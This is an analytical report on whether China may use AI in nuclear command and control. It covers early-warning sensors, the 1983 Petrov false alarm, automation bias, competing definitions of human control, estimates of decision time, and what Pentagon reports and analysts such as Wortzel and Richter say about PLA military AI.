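# What US officials have concluded about China and AI in nuclear command and control

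## How nuclear command works and where AI could enter it

Nuclear command and control is the system of people, procedures, sensors and communications that a state uses to detect an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons and send the order. These systems have used computers for decades. Newer machine-learning programs can sort sensor data, summarise intelligence and draft plans, and the US and Chinese armed forces are both adopting them. American officials have tried to find out how far China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), intend to use AI in nuclear operations, and have sought a promise from Beijing that people will stay in control. The scope of such a promise depends on where in the system AI is used.

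US doctrine divides nuclear command and control into force management, planning, situation monitoring, decision-making and force direction, according to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. Put simply, in a crisis, sensors detect a launch, analysts judge whether it is real, leaders decide how to respond, staff send any order in a form that crews can authenticate, and the crews execute it.

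### From the sensor to the launch crew

Satellites detect the heat of a missile's exhaust, and ground radars detect the warheads later, once they rise above the horizon. Software already helps with this stage. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes warning systems in which rule-based programs identify a launch, calculate the trajectory and pass the result to human operators for validation. A program that learns from data, instead of following rules written by engineers, might sort cluttered radar tracks better. It might also report an attack that is not happening (a false positive) or miss one that is (a false negative), and *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, 2025) warns that reliance on AI may increase both risks. The Center for Arms Control and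 Non-Proliferation considers a false positive the worst case, because leaders could start a nuclear war in response to an attack that is not happening.

Analysts then have to decide whether to trust the sensor data. They compare sources and ask whether the pattern looks like an attack anyone would launch. AI could merge the feeds for them. Mishra and Reiner give the example of Pathfinder, a tool at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America. It combines data from more than 300 sensors that was previously kept in separate systems. Language software could also scan diplomatic messages and intelligence reports for signs of escalation, and predictive programs could estimate the probability of each threat. Analysts may trust those estimates more than they should. Merging the feeds may also hide disagreements between sensors, which are useful evidence.

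Leaders would have very little time to respond to an apparent nuclear attack. According to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000), Soviet radars in the early 1980s might have given Moscow 15 minutes to choose a course of action, and early-warning satellites were meant to extend that to perhaps 30. AI could serve here as decision support, meaning software that filters data, assesses threats or proposes options while a person makes the choice. But the software could leave out a good option, or rank the options on assumptions that nobody has time to examine. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study of how AI models behave in simulated nuclear crises, cites the strategy scholar James Johnson's worry that shorter timelines and opaque machine reasoning could undermine the careful signalling on which stability depends. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*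 (2026) grants that handing decisions to AI could make them more rational, but adds that an AI with uneven abilities may overlook things people grasp intuitively, and that adversaries can manipulate today's leading systems.

Once leaders have decided, the order has to reach the forces, and the crews have to confirm that it is genuine, normally by checking codes in the message against codes they already hold. Mishra and Reiner describe programs that manage the flow of information, strengthen cybersecurity and predict equipment failures. All of these could help a message get through a damaged network. An error in such a program could delay a valid order, including an order to stand down, or, worse, let a forged order through.

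At the end of the chain, a crew launches the weapon. AI could run checks on the missile or, at the extreme, launch it without human involvement, which would leave nobody able to refuse a launch caused by an error earlier in the chain. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* counts the Soviet "dead hand", a Cold War system for retaliating even if an attack had killed the leadership, as a precedent for automating launch decisions. It suggests that automation might tempt weaker states that are losing ground.

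Perry World House (2026), a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, observes that public discussion tends to begin with an algorithm that launches nuclear weapons by itself, a scenario governments have found relatively easy to disavow. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* predicts that AI's role in US nuclear forces will instead grow first in early-warning sensors and decision-support tools.

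### The false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a bunker south of Moscow, where his job was to check warnings from the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites. A siren went off and the screen showed a missile launch from the United States, then four more. The computer rated the alert's reliability "highest", as Petrov recalled in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013). He rang army headquarters and reported a malfunction.

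Petrov had several reasons to doubt the alert, none of them conclusive. His briefings had taught him that an American attack would be massive, so five missiles made no sense. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) recounts that ground radars showed no sign of an attack. The alert had also passed 28 or 29 levels of checks so cleanly that he grew suspicious. He later put the odds that it was real at 50-50. He knew he had been right only after 23 minutes had passed without an explosion.

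Forden and colleagues think the cause was sunlight. Near the autumn equinox, the sun, the satellite and the missile fields at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana could line up so that high clouds above the base reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensors. The designers had chosen the viewing angle to keep stray sunlight out.

Popular accounts probably overstate Petrov's role when they credit him with saving the world. His bunker was one layer of several. A validated warning would have gone on to the main early-warning command centre, and the leadership would still have had to decide how to respond. But the episode shows what it takes to overrule a machine. Petrov had evidence from a source other than the satellites and a firm idea of what a real attack would look like. He also had to go against the protocol, which required the duty officer to base the decision on the computer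 readouts. He was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and he believed that any of his colleagues would have raised the alarm.

### Automation bias

If Petrov judged them correctly, those colleagues would have shown automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's output even when other evidence points the other way. This bias can lead people to act on a wrong output, or to fail to act because the machine gave no prompt. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) describes the second error among people who review the safety of civil nuclear plants. They take the lack of a software flag as evidence that nothing is wrong, when it may reflect only the limits of detection or gaps in the training data. The equivalent in a warning centre would be an analyst who passes over a faint radar return because the software has not flagged it.

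The fault may lie with technical design or the organisation rather than the operator. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, examines all three, and the Soviet rule about computer readouts is a clear example of an organisational cause. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) makes the same point about modern armies, where standing procedures that tell personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants can lead to bad results even if no individual is biased.

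That paper also compared cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with the general public, in what it describes as the first direct experiment on automation bias in a military population. The cadets scored nearly twice as high on knowledge of AI and were less than half as likely to trust a mistaken chatbot, Defense One (2026) reported. So training seems to help, but it is much less clear how much it would help during a night shift, with missiles on the screen and minutes to decide.

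Too much distrust can also be a mistake. Researchers study algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's output even when it is right. If the 1983 attack had been real, Petrov's doubts would have deprived his leaders of the minutes of warning the satellites were meant to provide.

Pavel Podvig, one of the researchers who traced the sunlight, is more pessimistic about human supervision. In *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), he argues that "having a human in the loop does not really guarantee anything". Operators work through checklists, which tend to override their own judgment. If a sophisticated AI generated the threat display, calling higher headquarters might not help, because headquarters might not know how the AI had produced it either. Podvig still wants people in the system, but he thinks its basic design and assumptions matter more, including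 the assumption that the enemy could attack at any minute.

### Three different limits

SIPRI found no agreement on what "human control" or "human in the loop" means, though governments talk about human control as if it were one thing. Such phrases can refer to at least three different rules.

The loosest rule, and the easiest to accept, is that a human makes the final decision. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed roughly this rule in the Lima statement of 16 November 2024, which affirmed "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (quoted in Lonergan (2026), *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). According to the European Leadership Network (2025), the five nuclear-weapon states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) seem to agree on it implicitly, while foreseeing several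 ways for AI to support the humans who decide.

A broader rule requires human involvement in every step that informs the decision or carries it out. The United States has adopted a version of this rule for its own forces. In a 2025 statement that Mishra and Reiner reproduce, US Strategic Command, which runs those forces, promises a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's nuclear decision. The standard covers the radar analyst and the launch crew as well as the president. It does not ban AI, and the command says it will use AI to "enable and accelerate" human decisions. What the standard requires in practice depends on which actions count as critical and whether the human involved must check the AI's output or can approve it without checking.

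The strictest rule would keep AI out of nuclear command and control altogether. Antony Blinken came close to this position as US secretary of state when he said that AI "should not be in the loop" (quoted by Podvig). Inter Press Service (2026) reported that the United Nations has called integrating AI into nuclear command an unacceptable risk. Taken literally, the rule would ban the rule-based programs in missile warning systems, which Mishra and Reiner class as AI, so it needs to specify which software counts. Podvig suspects that the difference between AI and older computing may be only a matter of degree.

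Suppose a neural network sorts radar tracks and marks forty of them as incoming warheads. Analysts forward the count without looking at the raw tracks, and a president orders retaliation. This satisfies the loosest rule because a human made the final decision, even if the forty tracks were reflections off clouds. The informing-and-executing standard would have required a person to take part in the sorting or the assessment, and it is debatable whether forwarding the count qualifies. The strictest rule would have excluded the network.

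### China's arrangement

Xi chairs the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party body that commands the PLA, including its nuclear forces. In *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Systems of the People's Republic of China* (2019), Cunningham concluded from Chinese military textbooks and newspapers that the commission and the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's top leadership, must authorise both the alerting and the use of nuclear weapons. The commission has commanded the missile force directly since 1967, while orders to the other services pass through regional commands. Cunningham found no evidence that leaders had authorised anyone below them to launch if an attack killed the leadership.

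This chain already uses software. By the early 2000s the missile force had an automated command network that transmits orders, combines intelligence and lets distant commanders watch launch preparations live. Headquarters can also use it to skip levels of command and send an order straight to a launch unit. The network doesn't require modern AI, but AI could be added to it.

China's best-known safeguard is its traditional practice of storing warheads apart from the missiles that would carry them. According to a study that The Washington Times (2026) described, the main depot is a hardened facility at Baoji, and troops would move warheads from there by road or rail to six missile bases in a crisis. Cunningham reads the separate storage as a sign that Chinese leaders care more about preventing unauthorized launches than about making sure every weapon survives a first strike.

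In *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate that China has about 620 warheads and think nearly all are still stored apart from their launchers. Some US officials have told the researchers that missile submarines carry warheads on patrol, but this is unconfirmed. A few land-based missiles may also receive warheads during exercises. The researchers think Xi's purges of senior officers make it unlikely that he would hand warheads to the military in normal times. In its April 2026 report to the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference, China described a "moderate level of alert", which the Central Military Commission would raise under nuclear threat.

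Under its no-first-use policy, China also says it will never be the first to use nuclear weapons "at any time and under any circumstances". Outsiders disagree about how firm this pledge is. Kristensen and colleagues see little evidence that Beijing has departed from it, but report that Chinese officials have privately reserved the right to respond with nuclear weapons if a conventional attack hit China's nuclear forces. The Pentagon judged in its 2024 report that Beijing would probably consider using nuclear weapons first if defeat over Taiwan gravely threatened the Communist Party's survival.

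No first use matters for AI because it makes knowing whether an attack has happened unusually important. A state that waits to absorb a strike can confirm the attack from the explosions, and in the late 1980s China built a network of instruments to detect nuclear blasts on its territory. A state that launches on warning, while the enemy's missiles are still in the air, has to rely on its sensors, its software and the people reading them. If they mistakenly report an attack, its retaliation would be a first strike. Cunningham wrote in 2019 that some Chinese strategists disputed whether launch on warning was compatible with no first use, and that others thought it left too little margin for a false alarm. The Pentagon now believes that China intends to move to launch on warning, which it calls an early warning counterstrike.

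## What the Pentagon reports say about China's nuclear warning system

Every year the Pentagon sends Congress an unclassified report on China's armed forces, usually called the China Military Power Report. The latest edition, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025* (2025), came out on 23 December 2025 under the Pentagon's new name, the Department of War. No 2026 edition seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The 2025 edition's nuclear section is roughly three pages long, and only about half a page covers how China would detect and respond to an attack.

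In that half page, the Pentagon judges that China "probably made progress" in 2024 towards an early warning counterstrike capability, which it describes as "similar to launch on warning". It says China will likely keep refining the capability and training for it through the rest of the decade.

### Satellites, radars and silos

The first warning would come from satellites. According to the Department of War, China probably launched two more early-warning satellites in 2024 and early 2025. They belong to the Tongxun Jishu Shiyan (TJS) series, also called Huoyan-1, and likely carry infrared sensors. They are in geosynchronous orbit, where they match the Earth's rotation and can watch the same region continuously. Kristensen and colleagues report a Pentagon estimate of five such satellites. Cheng (2025), in *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture*, counted three, probably without the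 two new ones, and noted that China describes them as telecommunications satellites.

The Pentagon says the satellites can "reportedly" detect an incoming intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) within 90 seconds of launch, and that an alert reaches a command centre within three to four minutes. The Pentagon uses "probably" and "likely" for its own judgements, whereas "reportedly" suggests that it is passing on a figure from a source it does not name. Erickson (2025), who lists the figures among the edition's most significant disclosures, omits the qualifier and writes of a Chinese posture that "includes 90-second ICBM detection".

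The Pentagon reports that China has several large ground-based phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically and can detect missiles thousands of kilometres away. It says they are probably meant to support early warning counterstrike. Cheng lists five sites, including Korla in the far west and two in the coastal provinces of Zhejiang and Shandong. The radars can probably corroborate an alert that came first from a satellite. Because the two kinds of sensor work on different physical principles, whatever causes a false reading in one is unlikely to cause one in the other. US forces require such agreement between independent sensors, a rule known as dual phenomenology. The Pentagon says Chinese radars could provide this confirmation, but it does not say whether Chinese procedures require it.

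The missiles that would launch on this warning are in three new silo fields near Yumen, Hami and Ordos in northern and western China. China has built about 320 silos there since 2020, according to *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026). The Pentagon thinks the PLA has likely loaded more than 100 of them with DF-31-class missiles, and that these are "very likely" meant to support early warning counterstrike. The missiles use solid fuel, so crews do not have to fuel them before launch. In December 2024, the PLA also launched several ICBMs in quick succession from a training centre, which the Pentagon takes as a sign that it could launch missiles from many silos at short notice. Outsiders had not known about that test, according to Arms Control Today's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*, though the Pentagon had noted a similar one in September 2023.

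The Pentagon does not say whether the missiles in China's silos carry nuclear warheads, and Kristensen and colleagues say outsiders do not know. This uncertainty also affects estimates of China's stockpile. The Pentagon puts the stockpile in the "low 600s" through 2024, with production slower than in earlier years, and gives no figure for 2025. Kristensen and colleagues can reach a total above 600 from the forces they can observe only by assigning up to 160 warheads to the new silos. They do so because they assume China has made warheads for missiles it is still fielding.

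### How the assessment has changed since 2020

The Pentagon has repeatedly revised its estimates and projections of China's nuclear stockpile. In 2020 it estimated a stockpile in the low 200s and expected it to double over the next decade. In 2021 it projected as many as 1,000 deliverable warheads by 2030. In 2022 it estimated more than 400 warheads and projected about 1,500 by 2035. It dropped the 2035 projection in 2023, when it estimated more than 500 warheads, and raised its estimate to more than 600 in 2024. It still forecasts over 1,000 by 2030, despite the recent slowdown.

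Kristensen and colleagues suspect that the Pentagon extended the growth from 2019 to 2023 in a straight line. They call the resulting projection feasible but note that earlier US forecasts were too high. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected more than 800 Chinese warheads by 1994, and in 1999 it projected over 460 by 2020, more than twice what the Pentagon found that year.

The two latest editions of the Pentagon's report differ in emphasis on launch on warning. In 2024 the Pentagon saw China's new silos and sensors as signs that China intended to move to a launch-on-warning posture. It reported exercises in which the missile force rehearsed receiving warning of a nuclear strike and launching in response. It also described "high alert duty" drills, in which a brigade keeps one battalion ready to fire quickly while other units stay in peacetime status. Cheng reads the 2024 edition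 as equating early warning counterstrike with launch on warning. The 2025 edition describes early warning counterstrike as "similar to" launch on warning and credits China with progress on "attempts to achieve" the capability.

China could have a capability, which is what its equipment allows, without adopting a posture, which is a standing rule about how its forces will behave. But it would be a mistake to read much into the milder phrasing. *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* (Korda, 2026) explains that the nuclear section is shorter because the new format focuses on recent information and no longer repeats older assessments.

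Research for a Pentagon agency reached a compatible result a month earlier. *Implications of a PRC Shift to a Launch-on-Warning Nuclear Posture* (Logan and Saunders, 2025) found that China had all it needed for a rudimentary launch-on-warning posture: sensors that can track an attack, missiles ready at short notice, and a command system fast enough to connect them. It also found that the PLA did not appear to have changed its posture yet.

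Chinese texts don't settle whether China would launch before enemy warheads land. A 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a PLA doctrinal work that Cheng quotes, describes such a counterattack, on condition of "truly ascertaining" that the enemy has fired nuclear missiles. The 2020 edition replaces the passage with a call for high alertness and a quick launch once an order arrives. Cheng infers that China wants to be able to fire before the first explosion without committing itself to do so. In a November 2025 white paper, Beijing said it was improving "strategic early warning, command and control", which Arms Control Today considers short of a confirmation.

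### How many minutes are left

The Pentagon does not estimate how much time Chinese leaders would have or give missile flight times, but physics gives a fair estimate of the flight times. A missile that covers a given distance with the least possible energy follows an ellipse, and its flight time depends only on that distance. Let θ be half the angle the flight spans, measured at the Earth's centre, and R the Earth's radius. The ellipse then has a semi-major axis a = R(1 + sin θ)/2 and an eccentricity e = cos θ/(1 + sin θ). The flight lasts 2√(a³/μ) × (arccos e + e√(1 − e²)), where μ is the Earth's gravitational parameter.

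The silos near Hami are about 9,800 kilometres from the US missile fields in Montana, for which the formula gives a flight time of 32 minutes. It gives 28 minutes from Montana to Moscow, close to the 30 minutes of warning that Forden and colleagues thought Soviet satellites might provide. A US submarine in the Philippine Sea would be much closer, roughly 3,000 to 4,300 kilometres from the three silo fields. Its missiles would need about 15 minutes to fly 3,000 kilometres and 18 minutes to fly 4,000. The powered ascent adds a minute or two to each time, while a flatter trajectory would shorten it.

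Some of the time is needed after the decision to launch, because the order has to reach the crews and the missiles have to get clear of the explosions. A 1975 study by the RAND research institute, cited by the National Security Archive (2019), found that American Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude "about seven minutes" after a president's decision. The Pentagon gives no equivalent figure for China, so the table uses the American one. It also uses the slower of the two alert times.

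| Minutes | Land-based missile, Montana to Hami | Submarine missile, 4,000 km | Submarine missile, 3,000 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 32 | 18 | 15 |
| Launch to alert at the command centre | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Decision to missiles at high altitude | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Left for judgement and decision | 21 | 7 | 4 |

These numbers are rough, and the last row may well overstate the time available. The Pentagon's sentence does not make clear whether the three to four minutes start at launch or at detection. If they start at detection, the time left in every column falls by up to a minute and a half, to as little as two and a half minutes for the closest submarine. That roughly matches Hans Kristensen's statement, quoted by Cheng, that a Chinese early warning counterstrike would allow "a couple of minutes of deliberation before impact".

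People would then use up some of the remaining time. A US warning officer has less than two minutes to evaluate and report an alert, according to a scenario in War on the Rocks, a national security website. After that, someone has to find the leader and explain what the sensors show.

Waiting for a second sensor takes far more time. Early US warning radars gave commanders 15 minutes' notice of a missile attack, according to the National Security Archive. If Chinese radars did about as well against a missile from Montana, they would confirm the satellite alert 17 minutes into the flight. Allowing seven minutes for launching, the leaders would have 8 minutes to decide instead of 21. Radar confirmation, a check that provided evidence against the 1983 false alarm, would therefore use more than half of the decision time.

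None of this applies on an ordinary day if China still keeps nearly all its warheads apart from its missiles. The table describes a crisis in which troops have already fitted the warheads. Kristensen and colleagues think an attack would be more likely to follow rising tension, perhaps a conventional war, than to come without warning. Chinese leaders would then have had days or weeks to prepare, but they would also be more likely to believe an alarm.

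### The case that short times favour automation

In a June 2025 article for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, Alex Lewis Richter argued that China's move towards launch on warning "increases Beijing's impetus" to use AI on the data that inform decisions about nuclear use.

China's silos cannot move, and the United States knows where they are, so the missiles inside would survive a well-aimed attack only if China launched them before it arrived. Analysts would have only a few minutes to interpret a large volume of sensor data, and Chinese experts whom Richter cites worry that it could overwhelm commanders. Some of these experts expect AI to give leaders more time by screening the data faster and separating real warnings from false ones. They also foresee programs that propose responses. The argument is strong because even a government that feared false alarms would have a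 reason to want such software.

Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, argue that China may prefer sophisticated software to the slower rule that two separate sensors must agree. Their main evidence is a group of technical papers by researchers with links to the PLA, which describe models that combine measurements from several sensors into a single assessment of whether an object is a ballistic missile. Staff at a missile test complex in Korla, where China also has a warning radar, wrote one of the papers.

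Fusing sensor data this way reduces the harm from noise in one sensor and keeps the system working if a sensor fails. But the operator gets only a single answer. If the screen shows high confidence with three minutes left, he may be unable to tell whether the satellite and the radar each detected the missile or the program inferred it from one strong signal and one weak one.

Richter and Tom also find signs that the PLA values speed over caution. The main concern in 904 Chinese technical texts on AI, according to a 2018 analysis, was false negatives, or missed attacks. More recently, a research director in the missile force won praise for removing security measures that slowed command and control.

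This evidence is suggestive but somewhat thin. The fusion papers date from 2017 to 2022 and show what researchers were trying to build, which may differ from what the PLA has installed. Better missile tracking would also help to shoot missiles down, and Kristensen and colleagues think China's warning network could be partly intended for a future missile defence. Richter and Tom say that fusion does not rule out a two-sensor rule, and that no outsider can judge with high confidence whether China has one. Richter contributed to both articles, so they amount to a single line of argument.

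The Pentagon reports also do not predict that China will let a machine launch missiles. Richter and Tom consider automated retaliation unlikely, and point to a 2021 article in the PLA's official newspaper that warned against it, citing the false alarms of 1980 and 1983. Other Chinese writers doubt that AI is ready even for the warning stage. Real data on nuclear attacks are scarce, so a program would have little to learn from, and an adversary who understood how it weighed evidence could feed it misleading signals.

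### Slower ways out

The timeline weakens part of the argument. Twenty-one minutes is uncomfortably short, but it is enough time for people to assess an alert and decide what to do. The pressure comes from nearby submarines and the wait for radar confirmation. Because software cannot lengthen or shorten a missile's flight, a faster system might only bring the alert forward a little.

Governments can also respond to short decision times by looking for ways to extend them. Congress asked for a study of options for giving a US president more time to decide, which led to *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a report by Chambers, Warden and colleagues. China can already gain time by absorbing an attack and retaliating afterwards. Cheng notes that Beijing could build the whole warning system and still wait until after a detonation to counterattack.

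Whether Chinese leaders would accept that depends on how much of their nuclear force they expect to survive. Kristensen and colleagues are confident that no adversary could prevent China from retaliating with at least some missiles, because it has launchers in tunnels across vast mountain areas. They also doubt that the silos and exercises amount to a formal change of posture. For decades, China has planned to launch missiles quickly in a crisis to save them from a surprise attack, which need not mean launching on a sensor warning alone.

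Zhang gives reason to think Beijing is less confident. He attributes the buildup above all to fear that US weapons aimed at China's nuclear forces, together with US missile defences, could leave China too little to strike back with. Waiting to launch looks more dangerous if interceptors might stop the few missiles that survive an attack. But China can also respond to that fear without AI, by building more missiles and making them harder to find. Each additional mobile launcher makes launching on warning less urgent. The missiles in silos, however, gain the most from an early launch.

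A PLA exercise in November 2021, described by Kristensen and colleagues, gives some indication of how units now handle time pressure. A launch battalion learned that an enemy missile would "kill" it in five minutes. Instead of evacuating, which was the standard procedure, the commander ordered his troops to fire from where they stood before the missile hit. Reports of the exercise do not say whether the battalion had a nuclear role, but it saved time through an officer's decision and a well-drilled crew.

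An officer with a nuclear unit would have less freedom, because the party keeps the launch decision at the top. Analysts whom Kristensen and colleagues cite describe six stages of alert. At the fourth, certain base commanders gain the authority to launch, but only on a formal order from the Central Military Commission, which is the sixth stage. Cheng expects Xi to be reluctant to delegate launch authority in advance, because he has centralised so much power and seems to trust the PLA so little. If so, Xi also seems unlikely to delegate the decision to a program.

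That is a good argument against automated launch but a much weaker one against AI in the warning centre. Software that sorts radar tracks takes no formal authority away from Xi. It might even appeal to a leader who distrusts his officers, and if every decision has to reach one man, the minutes before it reaches him matter more. The time-pressure argument is therefore fairly persuasive about sorting and fusing warning data, but not about the launch decision itself. Errors in the warning data could still mislead the person who decides.

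The nuclear section of the Pentagon's 2025 report on China does not mention AI, although other parts of the report cover China's military AI. The section also does not suggest that short warning times are pushing China to automate. The closest it comes is a sentence about the flow of warning information "probably enabling a command authority to launch a counterstrike". In that description, a command authority receives the information and launches, but the report does not say how much of the sorting in between is done by people and how much by software. Because the report's new format leaves out older assessments, the omission of AI does not show that US intelligence has looked for it in China's warning system and found none.

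## What US reports and officials say about AI in China's nuclear decisions

Outside its nuclear section, the Pentagon's 2025 report on China discusses AI in passages on subjects such as war games, drones, cyberattacks and fake social media accounts. The Department of War does not connect AI with nuclear command, missile warning or the decision to launch in any of these passages. Most of the public evidence therefore concerns Chinese military AI in general, and how much of it applies to nuclear weapons is debatable.

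### "Intelligentized" warfare

The PLA describes its modernisation as three overlapping stages. Mechanisation gives troops modern machines, informatisation connects them through networks and data, and "intelligentization" adds AI and other new technologies. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) write in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* that Xi treats this last stage as a top priority. The PLA considers it essential to matching or overtaking the US military by mid-century.

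The previous edition of the Pentagon report, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China* (2024), gives the broadest official description. Its executive summary defines intelligentized warfare by the expanded use of AI and other advanced technologies "at every level of warfare". If that includes nuclear war, the PLA must be planning to use AI there too.

That inference is weak. Military writers usually divide war into tactical, operational and strategic levels, and the strategic level covers the direction of a whole war, whether or not it involves nuclear weapons. The phrase also describes how the PLA imagines future conflict, which may be very different from what it has installed. In the summary's next paragraph, on nuclear forces, the Department of Defense discusses warhead numbers, yields and readiness, but not AI.

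Press coverage of the 2024 edition highlighted other uses of AI. SpaceNews focused on how satellites and AI help China track US and allied forces and strike them precisely. The Pentagon also described generative AI as a way to make deepfakes, according to DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs*. PLA researchers had complained that they lacked staff who knew foreign languages and cultures well enough to write convincing material.

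In the 2025 edition, the Department of War links AI to military decisions most directly when it describes "multi-domain precision warfare", which it calls the PLA's core operational concept. The PLA would network its sensors and communications, use AI to sift the data, and find weak points in US forces to strike. The aim is "swift and informed operational decision-making". "Operational" normally refers to running a campaign, such as an attack on ships near Taiwan, so the phrase probably does not cover Xi's choice about nuclear weapons.

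The table lists the passages in the 2025 edition with the most information about AI in military decisions or the quality of China's military AI.

| Subject | What the Department of War writes | How firmly |
|---|---|---|
| Precision warfare | The PLA wants AI to process large amounts of information for faster operational decisions | Presents it as the PLA's vision |
| War games | The PLA is working to add more AI to its war games | "Almost certainly" |
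| Drones and aircraft | The advertised AI features are either hopes for the future or modest tools for narrow tasks | States it as fact |
| Cyber operations | Commercial AI will improve parts of the PLA's attack and defence | "Probably" |
| Decision-making assistance | China kept investing in AI for this purpose throughout 2024 | States it as fact |
| Language models | They are useful for answering questions that help with military decisions | States that they are useful, not that the PLA uses them |
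| Advanced chips | They will support faster command decisions | "Almost certainly" |

The PLA uses the war games to test its plans and show commanders how different courses of action might turn out. The Department of War does not say whether the games include nuclear scenarios. If they do, AI could shape the plans that leaders bring into a nuclear crisis, even if the warning centre uses no AI.

It gives a much lower assessment of AI in Chinese weapons. Several of the unmanned systems that China has advertised still need people to programme fixed targets in advance, pilot the machine remotely or provide a lot of other input. These limits don't rule out automated nuclear launch, because a machine for automatic retaliation, such as the Soviet "dead hand" from the Cold War, could be much simpler than a drone that finds its own way.

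In one passage, the Department of War reports that the Chinese Academy of Engineering Physics made progress on a laser component for a new type of chip, which will likely help the PLA's intelligentization. The academy also designs China's nuclear warheads, though the department does not point out this connection. The overlap is coincidental and is not evidence about whether China uses AI in nuclear command.

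### Language models and the people who might use them

The 2025 edition is more specific about language models, the technology behind chatbots. The Department of War says Chinese models narrowed the gap with the leading American ones in 2024. It lists three military uses for them: writing code for cyber operations, tailoring fake content for influence operations, and "question-answering tasks to assist military decision-making".

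An officer might, for example, ask a model to summarise the past week's US bomber movements or explain what an unusual deployment could mean. In a nuclear crisis, the answers could reach the people advising Xi.

But the sentence in the 2025 edition describes what language models are useful for. The Department of War adds that conferences, funding programmes, laboratories and industrial parks give the PLA "an opportunity" to put private companies' breakthroughs into military systems. It does not say whether the PLA has done so with language models, which officers would use them, or whether any of those officers work on nuclear forces. Without those facts, the passage is not evidence about nuclear command.

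In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform that offers commercial chatbots to its staff, DefenseScoop reported. This does not show that American nuclear command centres use chatbots, and any evidence that China's military uses them should be read with the same caution.

The Department of War also writes at length about China's shortage of advanced AI chips. This shortage probably matters more for language models than for missile warning, because a program that learns to sort radar tracks can be far smaller and would not need many of the best chips.

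The public version of the annual report does not link AI to China's nuclear command, and this omission is hard to interpret. The law also requires a classified version, so Congress may have read more than the public has. The Department of War admits no gap in its knowledge of AI in nuclear command, though it does admit gaps on other subjects. It writes "We lack information" about how Beijing judges some of its options for taking Taiwan, and it complains that China hides the details of its military goals for 2027.

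### Ratner, Wortzel and the two kinds of restraint

US officials' concerns about China's nuclear forces are not necessarily about AI. Ely Ratner, the assistant secretary of defense responsible for the Indo-Pacific when the 2024 edition came out, said that China wanted "more rungs on the escalation ladder", meaning more ways to conduct nuclear operations, and that the overall picture raised concerns about strategic stability. The Defense One article that reported his remarks also covered intelligentized warfare, so a quick reader could easily connect his concerns to AI.

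Ratner's quoted remark is about the range of nuclear options. More options could plausibly increase the demand for decision support, because Chinese leaders would have to choose among several kinds of nuclear response instead of just deciding whether to retaliate. Ratner did not draw that inference in the remark.

Larry Wortzel argued in the American Foreign Policy Council's *Defense Dossier* (2024) that the PLA is taking contradictory approaches to AI. In his account, China signals restraint and human control at the nuclear level, but at lower levels PLA authors push hard for autonomous weapons and AI-run "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to destroying it. Wortzel is a retired Army colonel and former military attaché in Beijing who spent 19 years on the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. He now works at a think tank and does not speak for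 the government.

Wortzel has read widely in Chinese military publications. He reports that about a third of the articles in one recent issue of *China Military Science*, the PLA's leading strategy journal, were about AI-controlled kill chains. Other authors were more cautious. He cites articles from 2022 and 2023 on the ethical risks of intelligent warfare and on how to govern military AI. Chen Yanbiao, who wrote a book on command methods for the PLA's Academy of Military Science, called Chinese forces "somewhat backward" compared with American ones, particularly in building integrated networks. Wortzel called the PLA's implementation of AI "spotty" in an email quoted by The Washington Times (2025).

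The contrast is useful, but it draws on two different kinds of evidence. Wortzel bases his account of lower-level ambition on what Chinese officers write for each other. For nuclear restraint, he relies on the Lima statement, which Xi was willing to affirm to an American president. Governments often sound more careful in public than their officers do in professional journals, so some of the contradiction may come from comparing different kinds of sources.

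A fairer test would compare PLA writing on conventional weapons with PLA writing on nuclear ones. The small amount of nuclear writing that Richter and Tom collected doesn't fit neatly with the idea that the PLA is restrained about AI in nuclear weapons and ambitious about it elsewhere. The PLA's official newspaper warned against automated retaliation, while technical researchers with military links worked on programs to combine missile-tracking data. If those texts are typical, the PLA is cautious about automating launch but fairly keen on automating warning.

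Wortzel also argues that the promises made in Lima "ring hollow". One of his reasons is that they leave out conventional war, which is true, but the omission doesn't break them. His other reason is that current decisions on strategic strikes already "rely heavily on AI-sorted large data models" to identify targets.

If this is true of China, AI already has a role in its nuclear planning. But Wortzel gives no source for the sentence and does not say whether he means Chinese decisions, American ones or both. Identifying targets is also mostly peacetime work, since cities, bases and silos do not move. Staff can spend months checking a target list, compared with only minutes for an attack warning. AI-assisted targeting would not breach the Lima statement as long as a person still decided whether to use the weapons.

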